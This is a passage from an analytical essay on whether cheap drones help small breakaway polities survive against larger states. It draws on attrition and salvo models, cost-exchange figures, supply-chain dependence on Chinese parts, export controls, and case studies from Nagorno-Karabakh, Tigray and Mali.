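The square law favors whichever side concentrates its forces, and this can help a small force. If the state split its 4,000 machines into eight groups of 500, a polity that kept its 1,000 together could destroy four of the groups in turn before it ran out. It would destroy 2,000 machines, instead of the 130 it would destroy if the state kept its force together. Slavík and Švigler prove a related result for battles fought separately. In both the square-law and the mixed model, a commander who wants to destroy as many enemies as possible should send each battlefield either nothing or exactly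 enough to win, with at most one exception. But drones make it dangerous to concentrate forces.

### Drones arrive in salvos

Erik Davis, a US Army colonel, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that Lanchester's laws don't fit drones well because the laws assume a steady stream of fire in which each shot does a little damage. Drones arrive in bursts, steer themselves or are steered by a pilot, and can be shot down on the way. In these respects they resemble the anti-ship missiles that Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, studied.

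In Hughes's salvo equations, the number of hits is the number of accurate missiles one side launches minus the number the other side shoots down. Dividing the hits by the number needed to disable one ship gives the number of ships the other side loses.

Suppose the polity has 10 launch sites, in place of ships, and the state has 40. Each site can launch five accurate drones at once and shoot down three, and one hit disables a site. The polity launches 50 drones at a state that can stop 120, so none get through. The state launches 200 at a polity that can stop 30, so 170 get through and disable all 10 sites. The polity does worse here than under the square law, where it would have done some damage.

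If drones become so cheap that each site can launch 30, the polity can send 300 against the same defences. Of these, 180 get through, more than enough to disable all 40 of the state's sites. The state could still destroy the polity many times over, so whichever side launches first wins.

Hughes calls such a situation unstable, meaning that the stronger side no longer reliably wins. His historical example is the Pacific war in 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could typically put one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers and two carriers attacked each other simultaneously, the larger fleet would win with one carrier left. Had they fought with guns under the square law, the larger fleet would have lost only about three quarters of a carrier. If the smaller fleet struck first, the larger would have one carrier left against two.

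So cheap drones can give a small polity a chance it would not have had in a gunfight. But that chance depends on finding the enemy first, and a large state usually has more satellites, aircraft and informants. The need to find the enemy first also gives both sides a reason to strike early, which is the danger Jervis described. A region that spends months debating independence in public would give the central government plenty of time to strike.

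Hughes still thought numbers were the most dependable advantage. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995), the published version of his study, he found that to match an enemy twice its size, a fleet needs ships with twice the striking power, twice the defences and twice the ability to absorb hits. He also warned that his equations could reproduce past battles once the facts were known, but that nobody knows the numbers to put in beforehand. He thought a more complicated model would have the same problem.

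A drone that destroys itself in its attack can't fire again, so the damage it does barely depends on how many others survive. Attrition from these drones is therefore closer to the linear law. The square law still applies to crews and launch sites, which can send another drone if they survive, and this is one reason both armies in Ukraine hunt crews. If autonomy removed most of those crews from the front, a large state would have fewer targets to use its numbers against, and the penalty for being small would probably shrink.

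Davis thinks each set of equations governs a different part of the battlefield. Where the enemy's drones are still flying, Hughes's equations favour spreading out. Once an attacker has suppressed the drones, Lanchester's equations apply again, and the attacker should mass quickly, take the objective and disperse. This fits Ukraine's advances in 2026, which began with attacks on Russian drone crews. Davis's view also implies that a polity that loses the drone battle in one place must fight there under Lanchester's equations, which are the least favourable to small forces.

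### A threshold in simulated swarms

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated two swarms of armed drones, one flying at a target and the other trying to stop it. They varied the number of drones and the quality of their weapons, and counted how many attackers survived.

The results fell on a single curve with a sharp drop. With too few defenders, most attackers survived. Around a critical number of defenders, which Clark and colleagues call the effective size of the attacking swarm, the number of surviving attackers fell quickly towards zero. A polity gets little protection for its money if it stops just short of that number, and nearly complete protection if it goes comfortably past it.

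The critical number rises in direct proportion to the number of attackers. Better weapons help the defenders, but less than proportionally. By the formula that Clark and colleagues fitted, a swarm facing four times as many attackers would need to fire about ten times as fast to do equally well, compared with four times as fast under the linear law and sixteen under the square law.

Clark and colleagues have not tested their simulation against real drones, and the exact figure would change if they assumed different tactics. In one run, 40 attackers beat 40 defenders with identical weapons because the attackers dodged and the defenders didn't. This fits Biddle's argument that the outcome of a battle depends heavily on how each side uses its forces.

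### What the state chooses to spend

The region of two million people imagined earlier faces a state of forty million. If both earn $10,000 per person, their economies are worth $20 billion and $400 billion, a ratio of one to twenty. But each side spends only part of its income on the war. If the region spends 10 percent and the state 1 percent, their budgets are $2 billion and $4 billion, and the state outspends the region by only two to one.

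A cost-exchange ratio of two to one in the region's favour would offset that. If the region destroys $2 worth of the state's equipment for every $1 it uses up, both budgets run out together. That ratio is far easier to reach than the twenty to one the region needed when both sides spent the same share of their income.

This relief lasts only as long as the state holds back. In the table, the region's share stays at 10 percent while the state's share rises. The table assumes that both sides pay the same price for a machine, so the number each can buy is proportional to what it spends.

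| State's share of income | State's budget | State outspends region by | Advantage region needs, linear law | Advantage region needs, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion | 2 to 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2% | $8 billion | 4 to 1 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 5% | $20 billion | 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 10% | $40 billion | 20 to 1 | 20 times | 400 times |

Good drones and a skilled defence might cope with the first two rows under the linear law, but even the second row looks very hard under the square law. The region has little room to spend more in response, since it already spends a tenth of its income. The state could go from the first row to the third and still spend only a twentieth of its income.

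Some costs also don't depend on a country's size. If a sensor network and the engineers to keep its software up to date cost each side $500 million a year, the region would have $1.5 billion left for machines and the state $3.5 billion, so the state's lead in machines would grow from 2:1 to about 2.3:1.

So the table is mostly a table of political will, and the region's best hope is that the state stays in the first row.

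### Interceptors against one-way attack drones

Published cost-exchange ratios usually compare the prices of attack drones and the weapons that shoot them down, and these prices have changed very fast.

In the Red Sea, the US Navy fired interceptors costing more than $15 million each during its fight with the Houthis, whose drones Davis prices at between $2,000 and $20,000. Each interceptor therefore cost more than 750 times as much as even the most expensive drone. The 2026 war with Iran began in much the same way. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March that the United States and its allies had spent billions of dollars on missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help.

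By then Ukraine had reversed the ratio. An essay for the Hoover Institution puts the price of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at about $3,000, and that of the Shahed and its Russian copy at more than $50,000. At those prices the defender spends about six cents for every dollar the attacker loses. Even if a Shahed costs only $20,000, as lower estimates suggest, and it takes three Stings to bring one down, the defender still spends less than half as much as the attacker. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen, 2026) reports that by August companies in the United States and India were racing to build interceptors for about $5,000.

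The United Arab Emirates had counted 689 Iranian drones by 2 March. Firing one $4 million Patriot missile at each would have cost about $2.8 billion, more than the imagined region's war budget for a year. Using Stings instead, one per drone, would have cost about $2 million.

Air defence costs more than the price of its interceptors, however. The defender has to detect each drone, which Ukraine does with a network of acoustic sensors, and keep crews close enough to reach it in time. The attacker also chooses when to attack. Launching 50 drones every night for 20 nights costs the same as saving them up and launching 1,000 at once, but the single large attack requires the defender to have about twenty times as many interceptors and crews ready at the same moment. If Clark and colleagues' threshold holds for real drones, saving up is the obvious way to overwhelm a defence.

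Cheap interceptors also protect the large state, so a region would find it harder to set fire to refineries until the government gave up. They probably still help the smaller side more, because a region may have one power station and the state has dozens. But they make it less plausible that a few thousand cheap drones can make any large neighbour back down, a common belief among people who expect drones to help small polities.

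Expensive drones have fared badly against weaker opponents. Miller (2026), in *Are Expensive Drones Numbered?*, counts more than 70 American Predator and Reaper drones, worth over a billion dollars in total, lost over Yemen and Iran against enemies with limited air defences. At least 45 of them were lost in the Iran war. A large state that wants to watch a breakaway region from the air will therefore probably use cheap drones as well.

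But cheap drones cost more to use than their prices suggest. Miller reports that armies launch 16,000 to 17,000 small drones a day in Ukraine and that 80 to 90 percent of them fail because of jamming, gunfire or faults. If a drone costs $500, each successful mission takes $2,500 to $5,000 worth of drones. That cuts De Carvalho and Schneider's figure for the price advantage from 20,000 to one to between 2,000 and 4,000 to one.

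### Ten times the border

A small territory has more border per resident. Take a square state 400 kilometres across and a square polity 40 kilometres across, each with 100 people per square kilometre. The polity has one hundredth of the area and therefore one hundredth of the people, 160,000 against 16 million. Its border is a tenth as long, 160 kilometres against 1,600. The polity therefore has 1,000 residents per kilometre of border, while the state has 10,000.

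If holding a kilometre takes 30 people, counting drone crews, their relief and their suppliers, the state needs 0.3 percent of its population and the polity needs 3 percent. This share falls quickly as a polity grows. At the same density, a region of two million would be about 140 kilometres across and would need 0.85 percent.

Lack of depth is the more serious problem. No point in a territory 40 kilometres across is more than 20 kilometres from the border. A polity this size could lie entirely inside a kill zone as deep as Ukraine's, leaving it no safe rear. The region of two million would have a core 70 kilometres from the border, out of reach of most small drones but within reach of one-way attack drones.

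One advantage of being compact is that a drone with a range of 20 kilometres, launched from the middle of the polity, can reach the nearest point on any side of its border. The polity therefore does not need to guess where an attack will come and spread its drones out accordingly, as a large state would. A friendly neighbour or a defended coast also shortens the border open to attack. But an enemy at the border is just as close to the middle, so the crews there would be under attack from the first hour.

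### When both sides build more

Drones get cheaper for both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the offense-defense balance when attacker and defender increase their forces in the same proportion. Most earlier writers had assumed that the balance would not change.

The first example is a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France had fortified only part of its eastern border before the Second World War, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940.

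Their model of an invasion works the same way. Suppose ten roads lead into a polity, each with room for at most 1,000 attackers. The defence has the local advantage, so each defender stops two attackers. The defenders don't know which road the attackers will choose, so they spread themselves evenly.

- With 1,000 on each side, the attackers all take one road, meet 100 defenders there and get 800 people through.
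- With 2,000 on each side, they fill two roads, meet 200 defenders on each and get 1,200 through.
- With 5,000 on each side, every road has 500 defenders, who can stop the full 1,000 that fit on it. Nobody gets through.

More forces help the attacker at first, because there are gaps to exploit, and help the defender once the gaps close. Biddle and his colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 1991 with a much more complicated model.

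Once the polity has 5,000 defenders, as in the last step, it can stop 20,000 attackers as well as 5,000, because only 1,000 fit on each road and the defenders there can stop that many. The number of defenders it needs then depends on the length of its border and no longer on the size of its enemy. This is the best argument from the arithmetic that cheap weapons could let a small polity hold out against a state of any size. A polity with too few people per kilometre of border would never reach that point, however good its drones.

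The argument assumes a limit on how many attackers can usefully fight in one place. Drones seem to have lowered that limit on the ground, since neither army in Ukraine can mass near the front. The argument also assumes that the defenders can replace their losses, because the model covers only one round of fighting and the state could attack again every month.

There may be no such limit in the air. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile attacks get worse as both sides build more missiles and interceptors. If 100 missiles meet 100 interceptors and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, 20 missiles get through. With 1,000 of each, 200 get through. A defender could escape this only by filling the sky so densely that nothing could pass, and its interceptors would probably get in each other's way first. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and attack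 several targets in turn, have a better chance of stopping everything, though success is far from certain.

Current prices don't remove the problem. Suppose the state launches 1,000 drones at $35,000 each, for $35 million, and the region spends about half as much on 6,000 interceptors at $3,000 each. It can send six after each drone. If each interceptor has an even chance of success, about 16 drones get through. If both sides spend ten times as much, about 160 get through. The region spends about half as much as the state in both cases, but it may have only one power station for those drones to hit.

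## Can a small polity get and keep the machines?

The attrition arithmetic holds only if a polity can turn money into machines. The imagined region of two million people could afford enough drones. Ukraine was using about 9,000 a day in March on a front a little more than 1,000 kilometres long, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site. To hold 280 kilometres, half its border, at the same rate per kilometre, the region would need about 2,500 drones a day, or 900,000 a year. At $500 each, they would cost about $450 million, less than a quarter of the $2 billion it could spend on the war. But it would also have to find 900,000 sets of motors, batteries, cameras and control boards every year, and most of the world's supply comes from China.

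### What a sustained defence takes

In *Drones*, a study for RUSI, Tollast (2025) estimates that Ukraine made about 600,000 FPV drones in 2023. In 2024 the two armies together used hundreds of thousands of small drones a month, which would fit a Ukrainian output of one or two million that year. Ukraine's output was four million a year or more by January 2026, when Bateman and Feldstein (2026) discussed the subject in *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?*

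The Egmont Institute (2026), a think tank in Brussels, expected Ukraine to make seven million drones in 2026. In July President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making ten million a year and could reach twenty million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). He wanted partners to pay for the increase, so he had a reason to quote a high number.

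Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The whole industry can't have grown that fast, because it would be making nearly 15 million a year. Army units and volunteers also buy drones, and the agency has probably taken over some of their purchases. The ministry credited foreign partners with part of the increase. The European Union paid Ukraine 1.2 billion euros on 7 October alone.

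China's share of the parts has fallen, but the available figures measure different things.

| Year | Drones Ukraine made | China's share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | one or two million (estimate) | 89% in the first half | Value of drone-related imports |
| 2025 | about four million | about 38% | Components in Ukrainian drones |
| 2026 | seven to ten million | 28% from January to August | Imported parts that came directly from China |

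The first share comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025), and the second from Defence24, a Polish news site. The third is based on customs data and comes from *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report warns that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China.

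Domestic parts can also contain Chinese ones. Ukraine assembles its own batteries but imports the cells inside them, and its motor makers import magnets and copper. Vyriy, a Ukrainian company, bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 percent of them in Ukraine. Yet nearly 97 percent of Ukrainian producers named China as a primary source in the report that FDD cites. Both can be true because a firm may make most of a drone itself and still need a few Chinese parts to finish it.

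Replacing those last parts would be expensive. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, estimated that switching entirely to Western suppliers could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut output by a similar amount. His company benefits from cheap parts, but the European Union seems to agree. By August it had reportedly exempted Ukraine from its procurement rules to let it buy Chinese components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

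### Parts, software, links and crews

Drone motors need strong permanent magnets, which usually contain the rare-earth metal neodymium. China produces about 90 percent of the world's neodymium, and one expert told Tollast that magnets from elsewhere would cost ten times as much. Tollast and another drone specialist estimated that the drones Ukraine and NATO countries plan to buy could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. Europe expected to make about 2,000 tonnes in 2025, with the first orders going to carmakers.

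A hobbyist can build a motor by hand, but Allan Evans, who runs the drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable cost. Chinese factories have spent thirty years learning to do that.

China has also withheld parts for political reasons. In late 2024 it stopped selling batteries to Skydio, the largest American maker of commercial drones, because Skydio had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio had to ration batteries until the following spring, according to CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*. A breakaway region would have far less to bargain with than an American company.

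Autonomy replaces some dependencies with others. A drone that guides itself doesn't need a radio link or as skilled a pilot, but it does need a small computer that can interpret video. Few countries make the chips, and a polity can't prepare for a cutoff if it doesn't know where its chips came from. Buyers often don't know this. In a 2024 survey of 200 companies that make circuit boards in the United States, 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

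Software is easier to keep, because a copy goes on working after the supplier stops supporting it. But the supplier may have built in features that the buyer doesn't want. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, sold a device that revealed where a drone's pilot was standing. Russia could use it to find Ukrainian crews until Ukrainian programmers changed the software on the crews' drones. A poor region might not have programmers who could do this.

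A polity whose drones need a satellite link depends on whoever owns the satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations calls Ukraine's suppliers, from Starlink to the Chinese manufacturers, "mercurial". Both armies in the Ukraine war had trouble with their satellite links in 2026. Autonomy may be most useful to a small polity here, since nobody can cut off a drone that has no link.

Trained crews reduce the number of drones a polity has to import. Tollast cites an estimate that FPV attacks typically succeed about 30 percent of the time, which is higher than Miller's figure for small drones in general. Poorly trained pilots do far worse. A polity whose pilots succeed 10 percent of the time needs three times as many drones to do the same damage.

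Drones also need replacing faster than most armies are used to. Britain received 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025, and the American military ordered 10,000 that year. At 9,000 a day, Ukraine would use up all 13,000 in a day and a half. A stockpile gives limited protection, because the enemy learns to jam or shoot down old designs. An analyst in Kyiv told the Associated Press that Ukrainian makers can redesign a drone in days, while changes can take months to pass through foreign supply chains. A polity that buys finished drones abroad will therefore often be using outdated designs.

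### Patrons and undeclared drone forces

Ukraine buys many of its drone parts on the commercial market. Rebels and breakaway regions often depend on a patron instead, and drones have made patrons easier to find.

Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, give two reasons why foreign governments intervene in civil wars with drones. Drones cost less to give away or use than many other weapons. More importantly, a government that intervenes with drones does not have to risk its own soldiers, so it faces less opposition at home. China, for example, was reluctant to send troops to Myanmar's civil war but supplied the military government with drones.

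They argue that drones also make civil wars more likely to start, because weak groups can afford some airpower, and harder to end, because neither side can advance easily. Their evidence is a set of cases, and they acknowledge the pattern won't hold everywhere. The argument about intervention seems the strongest, since it depends only on drones being cheap and uncrewed.

Cheap intervention helps a rebel region only if the government doesn't find a patron too. In Sudan's civil war, Iran and Egypt supplied the army with drones, while the United Arab Emirates supplied its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, with drones made in China. The manufacturing country therefore does not always decide who ends up with its drones.

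Recognised governments have an advantage because they can buy drones openly and receive them at their own airports. The Egmont Institute describes a "drone diplomacy" in which Turkey, China and Iran sell quickly and attach few conditions. When Ethiopia's government urgently needed drones in 2021, observers tracked 45 suspicious cargo flights into the country from the Emirates and six from Iran in two months. A breakaway region would need a border with a friendly state, or an airfield that its enemy could not hit.

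A patron may also keep the drones for itself. Zaid Al-Ali, who has supported peace negotiations in the Middle East and North Africa for more than ten years, calls this "Covert Remote Engagement" in *Sabotage from Afar* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A foreign state or its contractor flies the drones in somebody else's war and never admits to it. States used to send special forces for such work and risked their capture, as happened to South Africa in Angola in 1985. A downed drone reveals little, and its operator may be in another country.

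Al-Ali thinks this removes the pressure to make peace. Mediators usually wait until both sides find the fighting unbearable and can't see a way to win. If machines do more of the fighting, local forces lose fewer soldiers and can bear it longer. The patrons lose almost nothing, so they stay away from negotiations or refuse to say what they want.

The secrecy he describes also makes his account hard to check. He names the Emirates in Sudan and Turkey in Pakistan as examples, but nobody outside the governments involved can say how common the practice is. He also counts Ukraine, which flies its own drones, among the countries that drones have helped to resist a larger power.

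Still, if he is right about even a few wars, some polities that seem to defend themselves with drones don't control any. Berdal's findings suggest that a long stalemate might keep such a polity alive. But its own people would learn little about running the machines, and a patron that had risked nothing would lose little by leaving.

### How far export rules reach

China's export controls matter most, because China makes most of the parts. In July 2024 it lifted temporary controls on some consumer drones while tightening them on certain sensors and other components, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024). It also told exporters not to sell any civilian drone if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use it for military purposes, according to the wording printed in the trade publication WorldECR (2024).

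A rule that depends on what the seller knows is easy to enforce selectively. According to CSIS, Ukrainian manufacturers turned to European intermediaries, and the prices of some components reportedly tripled. CSIS also reports that China directly sent Russia $14.5 million worth of complete drones in 2023 and Ukraine only $200,000 worth. These sums are small compared with the trade in parts, but they suggest the restrictions hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

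China has since made its controls more specific. In August 2026 it began to review drone-related exports to the United States case by case, as Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) announced. A broader set of rules took effect on 18 November. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, explains in the state-run Global Times that exporters now need permission to sell:

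- autopilots designed for drones
- drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for three hours or more
- larger engines designed for drones
- radio equipment that lets one station control more than ten aircraft

Drones that fly for between half an hour and three hours, and can cope with strong gusts, go through a lighter procedure. Much of this regime concerns machines larger than an FPV drone. The rule on autopilots could reach much further, depending on how officials interpret it, because even small drones need some kind of flight controller. The ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. China can therefore allow or refuse supplies to each buyer without announcing an embargo.

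International agreements do much less to control commercial parts. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids governments from approving arms transfers that would break a UN embargo or that they know would be used for atrocities. It lists types of conventional weapon, such as combat aircraft, but does not name drones. Schwartz and colleagues note that some people think the treaty covers drones implicitly, but Schwartz and colleagues want a new agreement that covers them explicitly and includes all the major exporters. Even then, it would be hard to apply the Arms Trade Treaty to an ordinary motor that could go into a farm drone. Iran and Russia have not joined the treaty, and several countries have sent drones to Sudan despite a UN arms embargo.

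The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among governments to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. Its strictest rules apply to those that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Turkish TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms, falls below that threshold, and commercial quadcopters fall far below it. China is not bound by the regime.

### Can any embargo hold?

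Many people doubt that governments could cut off supply even if they agreed to, because ordinary shops sell the parts. Schwartz and colleagues cite a count of 91 non-state groups that launched drone attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018. They also describe an engineer in Myanmar who works in a cave, building drones for the rebels from 3D-printed parts and pieces of Chinese commercial drones. Ukraine is the strongest example, since its drone output grew about tenfold even though China tightened its export controls several times between 2023 and 2026.

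But the count of 91 includes any group that launched even one attack, and doesn't show how many drones each had. A group that needs fifty drones can hide its purchases in the civilian trade, whereas the imagined region needs 900,000 a year, more than twice the 400,000 farm drones that DJI said were in use worldwide in late 2024. An embargo might therefore prevent a defence on that scale even if it can't stop raids.

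An embargo can also work by raising prices. If everything the region bought cost three times as much, its drones would take $1.35 billion of its $2 billion budget. A richer enemy can push prices up further by bidding for the same goods. Ukrainians who tried to buy Chinese drones through a third country in late 2022 lost a bidding war to Russia, and Ukrainian buyers of fibre-optic cable have reported that Russians outbid them after the seller had accepted their offer. Russia could do this even though Ukraine had Western money behind it, so a state that outspends a region by ten to one could do it more easily.

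Much also depends on geography. Ukraine can bring in parts across its land borders with several friendly countries, but a region surrounded by the state it is leaving would have to smuggle everything through enemy territory.

Ukraine has begun to protect itself against a complete cutoff of Chinese components. Several companies there now make drones without them, according to Defence24, though DroneXL notes that some raw materials probably still come from China. A Ukrainian motor costs about $150 and a Chinese one $70, so DroneXL sees these drones as insurance and doesn't expect Ukraine to mass-produce them soon. Ukraine has tens of millions of people, an established arms industry and foreign money, and it still needed more than four years of war to get this far.

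### A supplier in place of a ruler

A region that drives out the central government gains control of its taxes, courts, schools and police. Most arms suppliers don't want to run any of these. Turkey, for instance, sets no human rights conditions on its military sales to African governments. Relying on such a supplier instead of being ruled by the central government would be a real gain in self-government, though the region's people might not benefit.

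But a supplier can decide whether the polity survives the next attack, so it can demand a great deal. How much depends on whether the polity has other suppliers and how long it could last without any. Ukraine depends on China for parts, on Europe for money and on an American company for satellite links. Any of them could hurt it badly, but none controls everything it needs, and it could still make some drones if China stopped selling to it. A territory whose only patron also flies its drones could hardly refuse anything the patron cared about.

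Complete independence from foreign suppliers is too strict a standard, since even the United States makes only about a tenth of the strong magnets it uses. A better test is whether a polity could refuse its main supplier's demands and still defend itself a year later. Ukraine probably could, though it would suffer heavily. Most breakaway regions could not, so leaving their ruler would make them dependent on a patron. They might still prefer that if the patron wanted less from them than the ruler did.

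## What happened to rebels and breakaway territories that fought with or against drones

Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records political violence around the world, counted six armed groups outside any government launching drone attacks in 2018 and 91 in 2023. Its newest count, in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), uses a different measure, the number of such groups that attacked with drones at least once in the five years to December 2025. ACLED counted 469, of which 58 did so for the first time in 2025. The other 411 started earlier, at a rate of about a hundred a year, so fewer groups seem to have started in 2025, perhaps because most of those that wanted drones already had them.

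These numbers show that drones are easy to get, but they are little evidence of whether drones help anyone govern territory, because the 469 groups include street gangs and drug cartels as well as rebels. In Colombia, where hardly any armed group wants to secede, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 333 in 2025 (The Guardian, *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount*, 2026). ACLED also found that government forces took part in 74 percent of the world's violent events in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global, so if drones were shifting power from states to rebels, they had not made states any less active.

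The wars themselves are better evidence. For each war, it helps to know who had armed drones first, whether the smaller side had a patron, whether it held its ground, and whether it won recognition or autonomy.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

The Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh broke away from Azerbaijan as the Soviet Union collapsed, and won a war that ended in 1994. For the next quarter century they ran a de facto state that depended on Armenia. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish drones, which destroyed about a billion dollars' worth of Armenian equipment, according to Schwartz and colleagues. After six weeks the breakaway state had lost much of its land, and what remained had about two thousand Russian peacekeepers and one road to Armenia.

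Azerbaijan closed the road linking Nagorno-Karabakh to Armenia in December 2022. When it attacked again on 19 September 2023, the territory surrendered within about a day. Armenia did not send its army, and the Russian peacekeepers did not stop the attack. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia, and the breakaway republic formally ceased to exist on 1 January 2024.

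Drones did a great deal of damage in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, but they probably had little to do with the territory's fall in 2023. By then its roughly 120,000 people had been under blockade for nine months, they faced a country of ten million, and Armenia, their patron, had decided not to fight. A good supply of drones might have let the defenders inflict heavier losses on Azerbaijan in the last attack, but it would not have brought in food.

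### Tigray

Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray has about six million people. Its ruling party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), went to war with the federal government in November 2020. It lost the regional capital, Mekelle, within a month and recaptured it the following summer. By November 2021 its fighters were advancing on Addis Ababa, but they retreated.

The scholars who expect drones to matter more in civil wars than in conventional ones credit the Ethiopian government's foreign drones. Brendon Cannon of Khalifa University is more doubtful. In allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, he argues that medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones are good at hitting supply convoys and small groups but much less useful against massed troops or for holding territory. Turkey's TB2 also has a range of only about 300 kilometres, so in 2022 Ethiopia had to move its TB2s to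 a base much further north to reach targets in Tigray.

Both views could be right about 2021. The rebels were hundreds of kilometres from home, so all their supplies had to travel a long road, the kind of target Cannon thinks drones are good at attacking. The government also had advantages besides drones, since Eritrea's army fought on its side and federal forces blockaded Tigray. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that having drones made the government less willing to negotiate. Peace came in November 2022, when the TPLF agreed to disarm and accept federal authority.

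That peace failed in September 2026. *War has returned to Ethiopia's Tigray* (Princewill, 2026), a CNN report, describes former enemies fighting side by side. Ethiopia accused Eritrea of now backing the TPLF, and Eritrea denied it. TPLF fighters seized Mekelle's airport on 23 September. Four days later, AFP's *Tigray TV station hit by drone, rebels advance in north Ethiopia* (2026) cited a humanitarian source saying the rebels were gaining ground.

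A week later, the TPLF had lost its capital, Mekelle. According to the Associated Press' *Ethiopian commander reports drone strikes in Tigray as markets reopen* (2026), the TPLF announced its withdrawal from the city, and government-allied fighters entered on 4 October. Many of them were Tigrayans from the Tigray Peace Force, a militia that includes former members of the TPLF's armed wing. The militia's commander said his side was carrying out drone strikes, though the Associated Press could not confirm this. The split among Tigrayans probably mattered at least as much as any drone strikes, because it gave the federal government local allies who could police the city.

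### Kidal, which changed hands three times in three years

Tuareg separatists have long wanted an independent state, Azawad, in the deserts of northern Mali. In November 2023 Mali's army, using Turkish drones and backed by Russian mercenaries, took the separatists' stronghold, the town of Kidal.

Mali's drone campaign was a less clear win for the state than it looked, according to *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025), a brief for the German research institute SWP. Mali had at least eight TB2 drones to cover an enormous country, and it launched 48 drone strikes in the year to September 2024. About 60 percent of the casualties were reportedly civilians, and after two years the government could point to one successful strike on an important rebel leader. Kurtz and colleagues thought that drones had reduced the separatists' ambitions but left open whether the separatists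 would adapt.

The separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), adapted by using drones themselves. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), quotes an FLA spokesman as saying that Ukrainians trained them to use drones on a thirty-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine rejects accusations that it supports armed groups in the region. The FLA first used one-way attack drones in July 2024 at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border, in a battle that killed more than a hundred Malian and Russian soldiers. On 25 April 2026 the FLA retook Kidal together with JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region.

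The rebels held Kidal for less than six months. According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, the army bombed the town for months until the rebels left without a fight, and the army and its Russian partners moved in on 6 October. A month later the town was almost empty. The army had advanced no further, partly because its supply line was already long and exposed and an offensive towards the border could harm Mali's improving relations with Algeria. The FLA said it had struck army positions with drones on 5 November.

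Reuters reports that governments in the region have lost control of the sky because of cheap drones, but at Kidal the army still had enough control to bomb the town until the rebels gave it up. The rebels' drones could threaten a parked aircraft or a convoy, but they could not stop the air strikes. The rebels also used few drones, while Ukraine uses thousands a day. JNIM and the separatists together carried out 235 drone attacks from 2023 to mid-November 2026, of which JNIM carried out 187, leaving 48 for the separatists.

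### What makes a territory easy to bomb

Kurtz and colleagues propose three conditions under which MALE drones give one side a clear advantage:

- The other side has neither such drones nor the means to shoot them down, which usually takes a state sponsor.
- The other side fights in the open, holding territory along recognisable fronts.
- The land offers little cover.

The researchers think African wars rarely meet all three conditions. Chad may come closest. Its rebels have no foothold inside the country, so they drive towards the capital in columns from bases across the border, through hundreds of kilometres of desert. One rebel leader told the researchers that a 2019 offensive, which French jets destroyed, "was suicide." Chad bought at least three Turkish drones from 2023 and used some to bomb rebel bases in Libya. The main rebel group there scattered soon afterwards, though a Libyan warlord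 was also arresting its members.

The second condition is hard for breakaway regions to meet, because they can't stay hidden once they start to govern. A guerrilla movement can escape drones by breaking into small groups and moving constantly, as Mali's jihadists did after 2013, when they stopped running towns and ruled the countryside more loosely. The FLA saved its fighters by leaving Kidal, but it lost the only large town in its would-be state.

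Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, concludes that easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage. Kurtz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but they set aside small drones, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Rebels seem to gain from small drones in ambushes and raids and lose to larger ones when they try to hold a town.

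### The Houthis and M23

The Houthi movement took Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014. The next year, a Saudi-led coalition with modern jets and armed drones began bombing the Houthis but failed to dislodge them. Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* reports about 388 Houthi drone attacks on the coalition, Israel and ships between 2018 and 2024.

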